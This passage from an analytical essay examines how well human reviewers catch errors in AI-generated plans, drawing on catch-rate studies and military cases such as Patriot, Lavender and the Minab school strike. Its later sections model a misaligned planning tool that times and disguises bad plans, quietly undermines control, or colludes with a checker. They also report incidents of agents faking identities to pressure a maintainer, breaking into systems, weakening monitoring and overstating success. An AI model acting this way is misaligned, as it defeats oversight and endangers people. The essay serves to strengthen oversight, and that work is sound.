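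The classifier may also have an advantage over human reviewers because it sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The classifier also did better on the overstepping actions when it saw neither the explanations nor the results from the agent's tools. The officer, by contrast, reads several paragraphs of reasons in favour of each plan.

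Giving people a classifier's results doesn't guarantee that they will use them. In a third arm of Yan's study, a model screened the 18 actions and sent only ten to the user for a decision, including all seven that overreached and three of the 11 necessary ones, which it had flagged by mistake. The 44 people in this group still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. The prompts described each action neutrally, without warning that it went beyond the request, so an explicit warning might have worked better.

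Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production systems. This advice is consistent with the experiment only if someone deliberately reviewing one important change does far better than the testers did with a routine prompt. That is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

### The catch rates side by side

The table lists the studies that report how many errors people or classifiers caught. A dash means the study's main results include no comparable figure.

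| Study | Reviewer and task | Share of items that were bad | Bad items caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, experiment | 1,053 testers approving commands | One prompt per session | 13.6% | – |
| Anthropic, experiment | Classifier, same dangerous commands | One prompt per session | 89% | – |
| Anthropic, earlier tests | Classifier, real agent actions | Separate sets of bad and ordinary actions | 83% | 0.4% |
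| Yan | 34 members of the public approving every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Yan | 44 members of the public, after screening by a model | 70% of prompts | 53.9% | 3.1% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers checking code | 33% silent defects, 33% visible failures | 39% of silent defects | – |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | 12 technology workers checking answers | 67% | 39–65% | 0–17% |
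| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 technology workers checking answers | 50% | 54% | 0–8% |
| Dong and colleagues | 12 teachers checking AI scores | About 25% | 44% | 10% |

"Caught" means refusing an action in some rows, fixing a defect in another and disagreeing with a score in the last, so small differences between rows mean little. The false alarm rate in Yan's second row is the share of necessary actions that didn't go ahead.

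When a quarter or more of the items were bad, people caught between 39% and 65% of the bad items, so rarity can't explain the misses. Reviewers missed errors because they didn't look in the right place, lacked the knowledge, found the agent's account convincing or didn't mind the result. The officer would face these difficulties even with a bad tool, and with a good one the rarity of errors would add to them.

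A rough calculation suggests how many more overreaching actions reviewers might miss when such actions are rare. The participants in Yan's study who reviewed every action had a criterion of about 0.66 and blocked 60% of overreaching actions. In the dashboard-camera experiment, drivers raised their criterion by 0.75 when road hazards became rare. The same increase would cut the share that Yan's participants blocked to about 31%. Anthropic's 13.6% is lower still, but its testers did a different task in a different setting, and none of these studies varied the base rate while keeping the rest of the task the same.

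None of these studies measured expert reviewers in a job with real stakes and very rare errors. Dong and colleagues used people with relevant experience, but about a quarter of the scores they analysed were wrong and nothing depended on the outcome. One of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* said the tasks had felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Anthropic's testers faced a rare error, but in a disposable environment. Anthropic's usage records come from real work but don't list the dangerous actions that users should have refused.

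The breast-screening study that hid 50 cancers in a clinic's normal work is a better model. A headquarters could copy it by planting 50 bad plans among 5,000, which would take about 167 hours to read at two minutes a plan. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the same 50 bad plans would require 50,000 plans and nearly 1,700 hours. Twenty officers with no other duties could finish in about two weeks, but the test would then lack one of the main conditions that produce complacency, which is having other duties.

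## Case reports from military command and targeting

Armed forces seldom publish tests with planted errors, so most public evidence on officers who review machine output in real operations comes from individual cases described by official inquiries or journalists' sources. For each case, it helps to ask how many recommendations the reviewer received, how long each review took, what they could check, and which errors they caught or let through.

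### The satellite warning of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the warning was false. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of rocket engines.

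Petrov took about five minutes to decide, according to David Hoffman's 1999 account in The Washington Post, which drew on interviews with him. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and Petrov knew the satellite system was new and flawed. He also reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

Petrov's case is weaker evidence about plan review than it looks, though people often cite it as proof that a human in the loop can stop a disaster. Real attacks are so rare that the odds favoured treating the warning as false. Suppose that the system raised one false warning a year and that the chance of a real strike in any year was 1%. A warning would then be about 100 times as likely to be false as real, even before Petrov counted the missiles. For an officer whose planning tool is nearly always right, the same reasoning favours approval. A siren also alerted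 Petrov to a possible problem, whereas a bad plan looks like all the others.

Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to obey orders, and that he thought one of them would have raised the alarm in his place. If he was right, the outcome depended on who was on shift that night. Petrov said he had a funny feeling in his gut, a remark that gave Hoffman's article its title. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI tools can discourage experienced analysts from using this kind of intuition, which they need to identify rare exceptions.

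### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot's software classifies the objects on its radar and shows the crew which ones to engage. In automatic mode, it can also fire unless the crew stops it. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

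The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage the Tornado. They had little to check the software's classification against, because the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed and the battery was still waiting for communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The crew's training had focused on recognising threats rather than spotting false ones. The board thought if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

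A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which a crew would have no time to consider each target. In Iraq, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare software error was likely to occur eventually. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

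The base rate in this case depends on what one counts. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is an extremely low rate. But in *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the decisions to fire were wrong. A crew that checked each instruction to fire would have found errors fairly common. Hawley also describes a senior commander's concern about the operators' apparent lack of vigilance and their absolute trust in the software. The official findings support the concern about trust more clearly than the one about vigilance, because a crew with one minute to decide and a poor picture of the airspace might have fired even if they were fully alert.

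### The Lavender reports

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. His sources, six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war, said the system had marked as many as 37,000 people in the war's first weeks. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in the relevant roles.

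At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. An officer reviewing 60 names a day would need only 20 minutes, so fatigue from a long watch seems unlikely to explain poor review. Rarity is also a weak explanation because, according to the sources, the military had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 10% were wrong. The errors included police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. Even an alert officer would miss most such errors by checking the target's sex.

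If this account is accurate, commanders knew the error rate and accepted it, so officers were hardly being asked to detect errors. Just Security cites the reporting as an example of overreliance on AI, because operators often treated the system's recommendations like human decisions. The officers may have had that attitude, but an order to spend little time on each name would lead even an officer who distrusted the system to give the same approvals.

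The Israeli military disputed the account in a statement to The Guardian. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Neither side has published the records that would show how long those examinations took, so the 20-second and 10% figures remain claims by anonymous officers.

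### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used AI on a larger scale when it attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Its forces relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 data sources and helps staff choose targets and coordinate strikes. In a demonstration described by ABC 17 News, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed the software moving possible targets into a workflow for military leaders. He said the work had previously been spread over eight or nine systems.

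US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the attack on Iran. Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time, according to a Washington Post report cited by Military Times. The strikes averaged at least one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't show how long each review took, because staff had prepared targets in advance and many people presumably worked on them at once. A better guide to the pace is a Bloomberg investigation, carried in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It reports that staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in past conflicts, but that Maven helped them do much of that work in several minutes before the attack on Iran. Those minutes were spent preparing lists, not checking individual targets.

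One of the first day's targets was a school in the southern town of Minab, where two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the military's main intelligence database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out among those recommended for the first day.

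This sequence doesn't establish that AI nominated the school. The wrong classification was years old, and people involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described a series of smaller failures rather than a single catastrophic decision. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) had reported in March that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans for the strike. The accounts are compatible if the software passed on a false record and the people who should have checked it did not.

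### What a reviewer could have found

There was evidence against the target, but reviewers would not normally have seen it. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and that by 2018 the school had a soccer pitch and markings for children's games. In 2019, an analyst noticed changes to the site and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. An officer reading the target's entry would have found a consistent description of a military facility. The false entry resembles the one in the hypothetical case where a database lists a radar station as the enemy's.

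It is less clear what the staff saw in the images. Targeting officials relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report relayed in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Images of that age would date from about 2019, after the play markings had appeared. If the school was visible and the staff overlooked it, that was a failure of detection, but if the images were older or too coarse to show it, closer inspection couldn't have helped.

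The investigation did find something close to automation complacency. Some staff at Central Command, which conducted the strike, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, although it isn't clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding problems in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. These staff seem to have relied on a check that Palantir says was not its responsibility, unlike participants in the flight simulations, who knew that the software was supposed to detect faults.

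Other reviewers might have caught the error. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the remaining specialists reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Their review had become routine, though it was not mandatory. It would have included mapping the civilian surroundings, although the Los Angeles Times notes that it might not have raised doubts about the site.

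Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Project Maven, says in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also says the targeting career field withered during two decades of counterterrorism, so that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. This resembles the loss of skill that worried Bainbridge, but Shanahan attributes it to neglect rather than automation.

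United Nations investigators reported in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this went beyond negligence. They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report is not binding. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by mid-October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* says officials intended to wait until after the November elections at the earliest, while a spokesperson said the investigation was continuing. Most of what the public knows about the review process therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously and may have had reasons to emphasise some failures over others.

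After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind each target and flags signs that the target should be disqualified. A person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. One can't tell from this how common stale records were without knowing how many targets it examined and how many of the anomalies were real errors. But if several were serious, the Minab site was not the only bad item on the list.

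### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes their findings in detail.

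An analyst at Special Operations Command had put information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report, then circulated it. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because officers used to trusting that format had no obvious sign that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

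The military prepared to intercept the ship. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that aircraft were already in the air and that two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials examined the report more closely only at that point, discovered how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had almost started a war.

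The officials caught the error by examining how the report had been produced. CNN's account doesn't explain what made them look. The size of the risk may have prompted a further check, which is worth the effort when a decision could start a war. Someone may also have known something about the ship that didn't fit the report. The report had already reached enough people for aircraft to be launched, so its earlier readers had either not checked it or not found the problem.

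The case rests on anonymous sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP, whose account The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said there had been other such errors but did not say how many. Nothing suggests that the chatbot was trying to deceive anyone.

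### What an approval proves

On 16 September, two days before CNN's report, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio reported. Someone who approves strikes has the authority to stop one, but to exercise control they also need enough time and information to recognise a strike that should be stopped. A log of approvals shows that they had the authority, but not whether they had the time and information.

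The Pentagon says that people make the decisions. *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans approved the strike on the school. This doesn't contradict the witnesses, because people can approve every target and still fail to notice a mistaken one.

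Retired commanders defend a similar distinction. David Deptula, who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports the targeting process or controls it. Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, favours using AI in target selection because it can search large amounts of data much faster than people can. On the available evidence, AI had a supporting role in the Minab case. The distinction between support and control matters for law and accountability, but it does not measure how well people detect errors.

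Official rules don't supply that measure either. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* that an operator could meet this requirement by authorising a recommendation after only scanning it. In June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum that called for "rigorous oversight" of military AI but did not specify who would conduct it or what it would involve, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Officials told CNN that the government has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before using it in operations. A headquarters could set a more testable standard by requiring its reviewers to catch a stated share of planted errors.

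### Learning from selected cases

The cases differ too much to give a common error rate, but the four questions show how each one compares with the officer's task.

| Case | Recommendations | Time per review | What the reviewer could check | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | One warning of five launches | About 5 minutes | Radar and the logic of a first strike | Caught |
| Patriot, 2003 | 11 engagements | About 1 minute for the Tornado | Radar display, with poor communications | Two passed |
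| Lavender, from 2023 | Up to 37,000 names, disputed | About 20 seconds, disputed | Mainly the target's sex, disputed | About 10% of names wrong, disputed |
| Minab, 2026 | Over 1,000 targets hit, number proposed unknown | Unknown | Recent images and a note outside the main database | Passed |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | One known report | Unknown | The manifest and the report's origin | Caught shortly before boarding |

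Only the Minab case may have involved a long run of mostly sound recommendations, and nobody outside the military knows how many were sound. In the Patriot and Lavender cases, errors were too common for low base rates to be the main reason human review failed.

These cases became public because people died or a war seemed close. An officer who removes a bad target from a list doesn't make the news, and neither does a strike on an empty building that the database wrongly lists as an arms store. Suppose that the Minab site was the only bad target to get through on the first day. The reviewers' miss rate would be 2% if they had stopped 49 others, but 100% if there were no others. The strike shows that a disastrous error can pass a review with many stages, but not how often that happens.

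The cases are also weak evidence for any one psychological cause. At Minab, stale data, a compressed schedule, staff cuts and trust in the software all made errors more likely. Secrecy hides who looked at what, which makes these causes harder to separate. In the case of the Chinese ship, journalists' sources also mentioned pressure to produce intelligence quickly, and younger analysts who are used to AI tools and may be more inclined to trust them. None of the accounts records how long a reviewer had been on shift, or whether detection had declined during the shift.

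In both cases where people caught the error, they used information that the machine's output didn't contain. Petrov compared the warning with what he knew about a first strike, and the officials in the ship case examined how the report was made. With only two cases, this could be a coincidence, but it fits the studies in which rereading an agent's work or rerunning its own example failed to reveal the error.

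Pentagon investigators could learn more from the first day's target list than from the Minab strike alone. They could recheck every site for stale intelligence, then compare the stale targets that reviewers approved with those they stopped. If Maven records when staff open each file, investigators could also see how long each review took and how late in the shift it came. More misses late in a shift would suggest a loss of vigilance, while misses mostly in the shortest reviews would suggest haste. If reviewers missed stale targets equally often however long they looked, the files most likely lacked the evidence they needed.

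## When the bad plan is deliberate

The software in these military cases made mistakes or passed them on, and nobody has suggested that it was trying to get a bad strike approved. A misaligned planning tool might try, and it could choose when to propose the bad plan and make that plan look sound. Both would make the officer more likely to miss it. Most of the good replies to this argument depend on the officer having information that the tool did not supply.

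### Choosing the occasion

*Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. It suggests that such systems might avoid any misbehaviour until they were extremely confident of escaping detection. Their bad plans would then be spread unevenly over the officer's career.

Suppose an officer catches 60% of bad plans on quiet days but only 10% on busy ones, and one day in five is busy. If bad plans arrive at random, the officer catches half of them. If the tool proposes them only on busy days, the officer catches 10%. A headquarters that worries about deliberate errors should therefore judge its reviewers by their catch rate in the worst conditions rather than their average rate.

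The same caution makes even mediocre review useful as a deterrent. Let *G* be what the tool would gain, by its own aims, from a successful attempt, and *K* what it would lose if the officer caught it. An attempt is worthwhile for the tool only if the chance of detection is below

*G* / (*G* + *K*)

If the tool would lose nine times as much from being caught as it would gain from success, this threshold is 10%. Raising the officer's detection rate from 3% to 9% would then deter no attempts, while raising it to 11% would deter all of them. This assumes that the tool can estimate its chances of being caught. *Scheming AIs* suggests that models of roughly human ability might struggle to become confident enough about their chances while people were also trying to trick them into revealing misalignment.

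Deterrence makes the officer's record harder to interpret. A cautious tool submits a bad plan only when the officer is likely to miss it, so a year without a caught plan could mean either that review deterred the tool or that the officer missed its bad plans.

### Making the plan look sound

In the earlier example, disguise cut the officer's d′ from 2 to 0.5. With false alarms limited to 1%, detection fell from about 37% to 3%. To get back to 37%, the officer would have to reject about 20% of sound plans, which few headquarters would tolerate.

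Breaks and shorter shifts would hardly help the officer catch disguised bad plans. Suppose the officer's mind wanders during one plan in five, and they approve those plans without taking them in. Eliminating these lapses would raise detection from 30% to 37% for ordinary bad plans, but only from 2.7% to 3.4% for disguised ones. Passi and Singh similarly argue that, for AI agents in general, people can intervene effectively only if they first know enough about the system, can see what it is doing and have enough control over it.

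The drop to 0.5 is an assumption, because nobody has measured how well military planners detect plans that an AI system has disguised. A clumsy disguise might even raise d′, for example if the tool gave an oddly long justification for a routine route.

### Disasters that are hard to hide

A catastrophic plan may be much harder to disguise than a slightly bad one. For example, many people know roughly where a nuclear-armed neighbour keeps its early-warning radars, so any of them could expose a plan that misstated who owned one. A larger operation also involves more crews, commanders and allies who might notice something wrong.

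Known incidents give this reply some support. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review in only five of them. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But the catalogue includes only incidents that somebody discovered, and METR can't rule out much worse ones that companies missed or kept quiet. Monitoring also requires reading the agent's logs, and the officer sees only the finished plan.

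In July 2026, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing on a cybersecurity challenge tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. The refusal is encouraging for human review, but the maintainer was judging code from strangers, not from a tool that had already produced a thousand good plans. AISI also warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

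Deliberately bad plans may also become better disguised. METR judged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but could not make them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months.

A plan can also lead to a catastrophe without looking catastrophic. *Scheming AIs* describes "early undermining", in which a misaligned system weakens human control before it is powerful enough to escape that control. A plan that moved a few sensors or changed who received certain warnings could do this without alarming anyone. The officer would have to recognise what the change would later make possible.

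### More scrutiny for higher stakes

A headquarters would presumably give a strike near a nuclear-armed neighbour more time and more reviewers than a supply flight. The Chinese ship case shows that extra scrutiny can work, because officials examined the false report more closely once a boarding was imminent.

This helps only if someone recognises that the stakes are high. If the tool writes the risk estimate that decides how closely people read each plan, a misaligned tool can rate its worst plan as low risk so that it gets the least scrutiny. The tool would have less influence if the headquarters sorted plans by facts from other sources, such as each target's distance from a border on a map that the tool can't edit. The sorting would still fail if that map were wrong.

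Extra time also helps only if the reviewer spends it looking beyond the plan, and not on reading the same false database entry twice.

### Ten chances to object

A large scheme might need many approvals, and a single refusal could expose it. If each reviewer has a chance *q* of objecting and the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers objects is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, ten reviews have a 77% chance of producing at least one objection, and 21 reviews have a chance of just over 95%. If disguise has cut each reviewer's chance of catching the bad plan to 3.4%, the chance of at least one objection in ten reviews is only 29%.

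The gain shrinks further if reviewers tend to miss the same schemes. In the invented middle case below, each reviewer has a 60% chance of catching any given scheme in one-fifth of the schemes, and a 2% chance for any of the rest. The average reviewer still catches 13.6% of schemes.

| How the ten reviews are related | Chance that at least one reviewer objects |
|---|---|
| Independent | 77% |
| Four schemes in five are nearly invisible to everyone | 35% |
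| All reviewers notice and miss the same things | 13.6% |

Anthropic's experiment gives some evidence that people and an AI classifier tend to miss the same dangerous commands. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 it caught (15%). Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate from the classifier's 89.0% to only 89.6%. If their misses had been unrelated, it would have risen to about 90.5%.

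If each of ten independent reviewers wrongly rejects 1% of sound plans, about 10% of sound plans will receive at least one objection. A single objection may therefore not expose the scheme. The staff may treat the rejected plan as an ordinary mistake and ask the tool to redraft it, which gives the tool another attempt. A headquarters would get more from its reviewers if someone collected their objections and looked for a pattern.

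### What base rate to assume

No one knows how often a planning tool would deliberately propose a disastrous plan. Rates based on incidents reported in 2026 vary widely, depending on what investigators counted and where.

AISI ran its cybersecurity test 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs (8%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are far from independent.

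An officer's tool would have different instructions, permissions and safeguards from the agents AISI tested, so the 8% figure doesn't predict how many of a headquarters' plans will be sabotage. AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. The agents were pursuing the task AISI had set them, and AISI can't yet say how far they understood that their targets were real.

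Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a much larger review, found that a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems in six of 141,006 test runs. That is one run in about 23,500, a rate about 1,900 times lower than AISI's. Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, and they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. The company saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

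Tests can also make a system look safer than it is, because the system may behave better when it detects a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that testers should allow for this, and *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that training can widen the gap between a model's monitored and unmonitored behaviour.

Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the AI research group Transluce had a language model grade about 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Among public sessions, 1.9% contained a severe case of the agent weakening monitoring or review without permission, and 1.8% a severe case of it overstating its success. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. Different models, users and projects may explain the gap, so a headquarters can't assume that either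 set of rates applies to its own agents. Overstated success matters for plan review because it misleads the reviewer about what the agent has checked.

Other counts have no usable denominator. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs point out in *Scheming in the wild* (2026) that experiments can't establish how common scheming is in real use. They searched X for posts sharing conversations with AI systems and found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026, none of them catastrophic. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. This suggests that growing interest in the subject doesn't explain the whole rise, but people may also have been using more agents. Dividing 698 by the 183,420 conversations collected would not give the rate at which AI systems scheme, because users are more likely to post surprising conversations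 than dull ones.

It may be more useful to split the base rate into the chance that the tool is misaligned and the rate at which a misaligned tool would act. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool has a 1% chance of being misaligned and that a misaligned tool would sabotage one high-stakes plan in 100. The chance that a given high-stakes plan is sabotage is initially one in 10,000. If the officer then proves that one plan was sabotage, the tool is certainly misaligned, and the chance that the next high-stakes plan is sabotage rises to one in 100. The officer can reject a plan with a random error and carry on, but the headquarters should stop using the tool after a deliberate error.

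### Planted test plans

A headquarters could raise the base rate that its officers experience by planting bad test plans among the real ones. At a base rate of one bad plan in 10,000, an ideal officer with a d′ of 2 who treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad catches about 0.02% of bad plans. If tests raise the experienced rate to one in 50, the same officer is predicted to catch 17% of bad plans and wrongly flag about 0.16% of sound ones.

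The prediction depends on how the officer weighs mistakes. An officer who thinks a miss is about 700 times as bad as a false alarm would catch 37% of bad plans without any tests. If the same officer came to believe that one plan in 50 was a real disaster, then by the same formulas they would catch 99% of bad plans but reject 63% of sound ones. People adjust their criterion less than the formulas imply, so neither extreme is likely. But a headquarters should watch false alarms as closely as hits when it introduces tests.

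Tests may barely help reviewers catch a well-disguised bad plan. With a d′ of 0.5 and misses and false alarms weighted equally, the predicted detection rate is practically zero even when one plan in 50 is bad, because the bad plan almost never looks suspicious enough to justify rejecting it.

In the last letter-search experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, planted targets helped even when participants received no feedback on them, so the benefit seems to come mainly from making targets feel more common. But participants who got feedback were more accurate overall, and only they improved at finding the target that rarely appeared among the planted ones. An officer who approves a test plan should therefore be told at once, because otherwise the officer wouldn't know there had been anything to find.

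The tests can include only faults that someone has imagined, and in the letter searches, planting some targets did not help people find a target that was never planted. Planting a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might improve the detection of weapons in general, but Becker and his co-authors say this needs further research. It is even less clear what the general category would be for plans. An officer who had practised on plans with wrongly chosen targets, fuel shortages and broken rules of engagement might still overlook one that subtly weakened the early-warning system.

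Officers may also recognise the tests, as airport screeners recognise badly merged images of weapons. Experienced planners told to get a disastrous plan past their colleagues would probably write the best tests, since they would at least be imitating a deliberate opponent. Raising the rate of bad plans to one in 50 requires about 200 tests for every 10,000 real plans. If each test took four hours to write, the planners would spend 800 hours on them, more than twice the 333 hours that officers would need to read the real plans at two minutes each. Reusing tests with different officers would save time but make leaks more likely.

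Most importantly, nobody must ever carry out a test plan. An officer who catches 17% of 200 tests will approve about 166 of them, and some other safeguard has to stop every one. If one of the 10,000 real plans is bad, the tests prevent an average of 0.17 disasters. If the tests were as dangerous as the real bad plan, a safeguard that let through more than about one in 1,000 approved tests would allow more disasters than the tests prevented. The headquarters could reduce this risk by using fictional units or targets that no real system would accept, but these would make the tests easier to recognise. It could also run the tests in exercises, but officers might read more carefully there than at work.

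### Checks that do not start from the plan

If two reviewers have independent evidence and combine it as well as possible, their joint sensitivity is

d′ = √(d₁′² + d₂′²)

Suppose disguise has reduced the officer's d′ to 0.5. Adding a second reader who is equally fooled, but whose errors are independent of the officer's, raises the joint d′ to 0.71 and detection at the 1% limit from 3% to 5%. Adding a check against a separate source with a d′ of 3 instead raises detection to 76%. It would take 36 independent readers of the disguised plan to match the d′ of that check alone.

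Before seeing the tool's reasons for striking the radar station, a second team could use a different database to look up who owns each target. It could also recalculate the fuel, flight times and likely civilian casualties from the original data. These checks would expose a false number or a missing fact, but only if the second team's data were separate, because databases that copy each other would contain the same error.

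Recalculation is less useful for judgements that have no single correct answer, such as whether a neighbouring country would treat a strike as the start of a war. In those cases, a second officer could write down the mission's main risks before reading the tool's plan, then check whether the plan deals with them.

AI systems could do much of this checking, and they don't get bored. They may also catch more when given better information. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. The attacks were artificial, so neither rate applies to ordinary use.

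But an AI checker may share the planner's faults. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three AI models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging *n* forecasters whose errors are equally large and have correlation ρ reduces the error about as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore worth about 1.2 independent ones, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. Forecasting differs from checking plans, but the result is a reason not to count three AI approvals as three separate opinions.

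Choosing a checker from another company should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more closely correlated between models that shared a developer or underlying architecture, and that accurate models tended to make the same errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities improved. A headquarters that replaced a weak checker with a better one might therefore catch more ordinary errors but lose some of the independence it relied on.

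These studies measured honest mistakes. A misaligned checker that shared the planner's aims might knowingly approve a bad plan. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. Those agents had the same task, so their cooperation doesn't show that a checker would help a planner it was told to police. But it is a reason not to let the planner and checker exchange messages.

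A headquarters could measure the faults its officers and its AI checker share by giving the same planted errors to each separately and counting the errors both miss. If that count is much higher than the two miss rates multiplied together would predict, the headquarters would gain more from a new source of information than from another reader.
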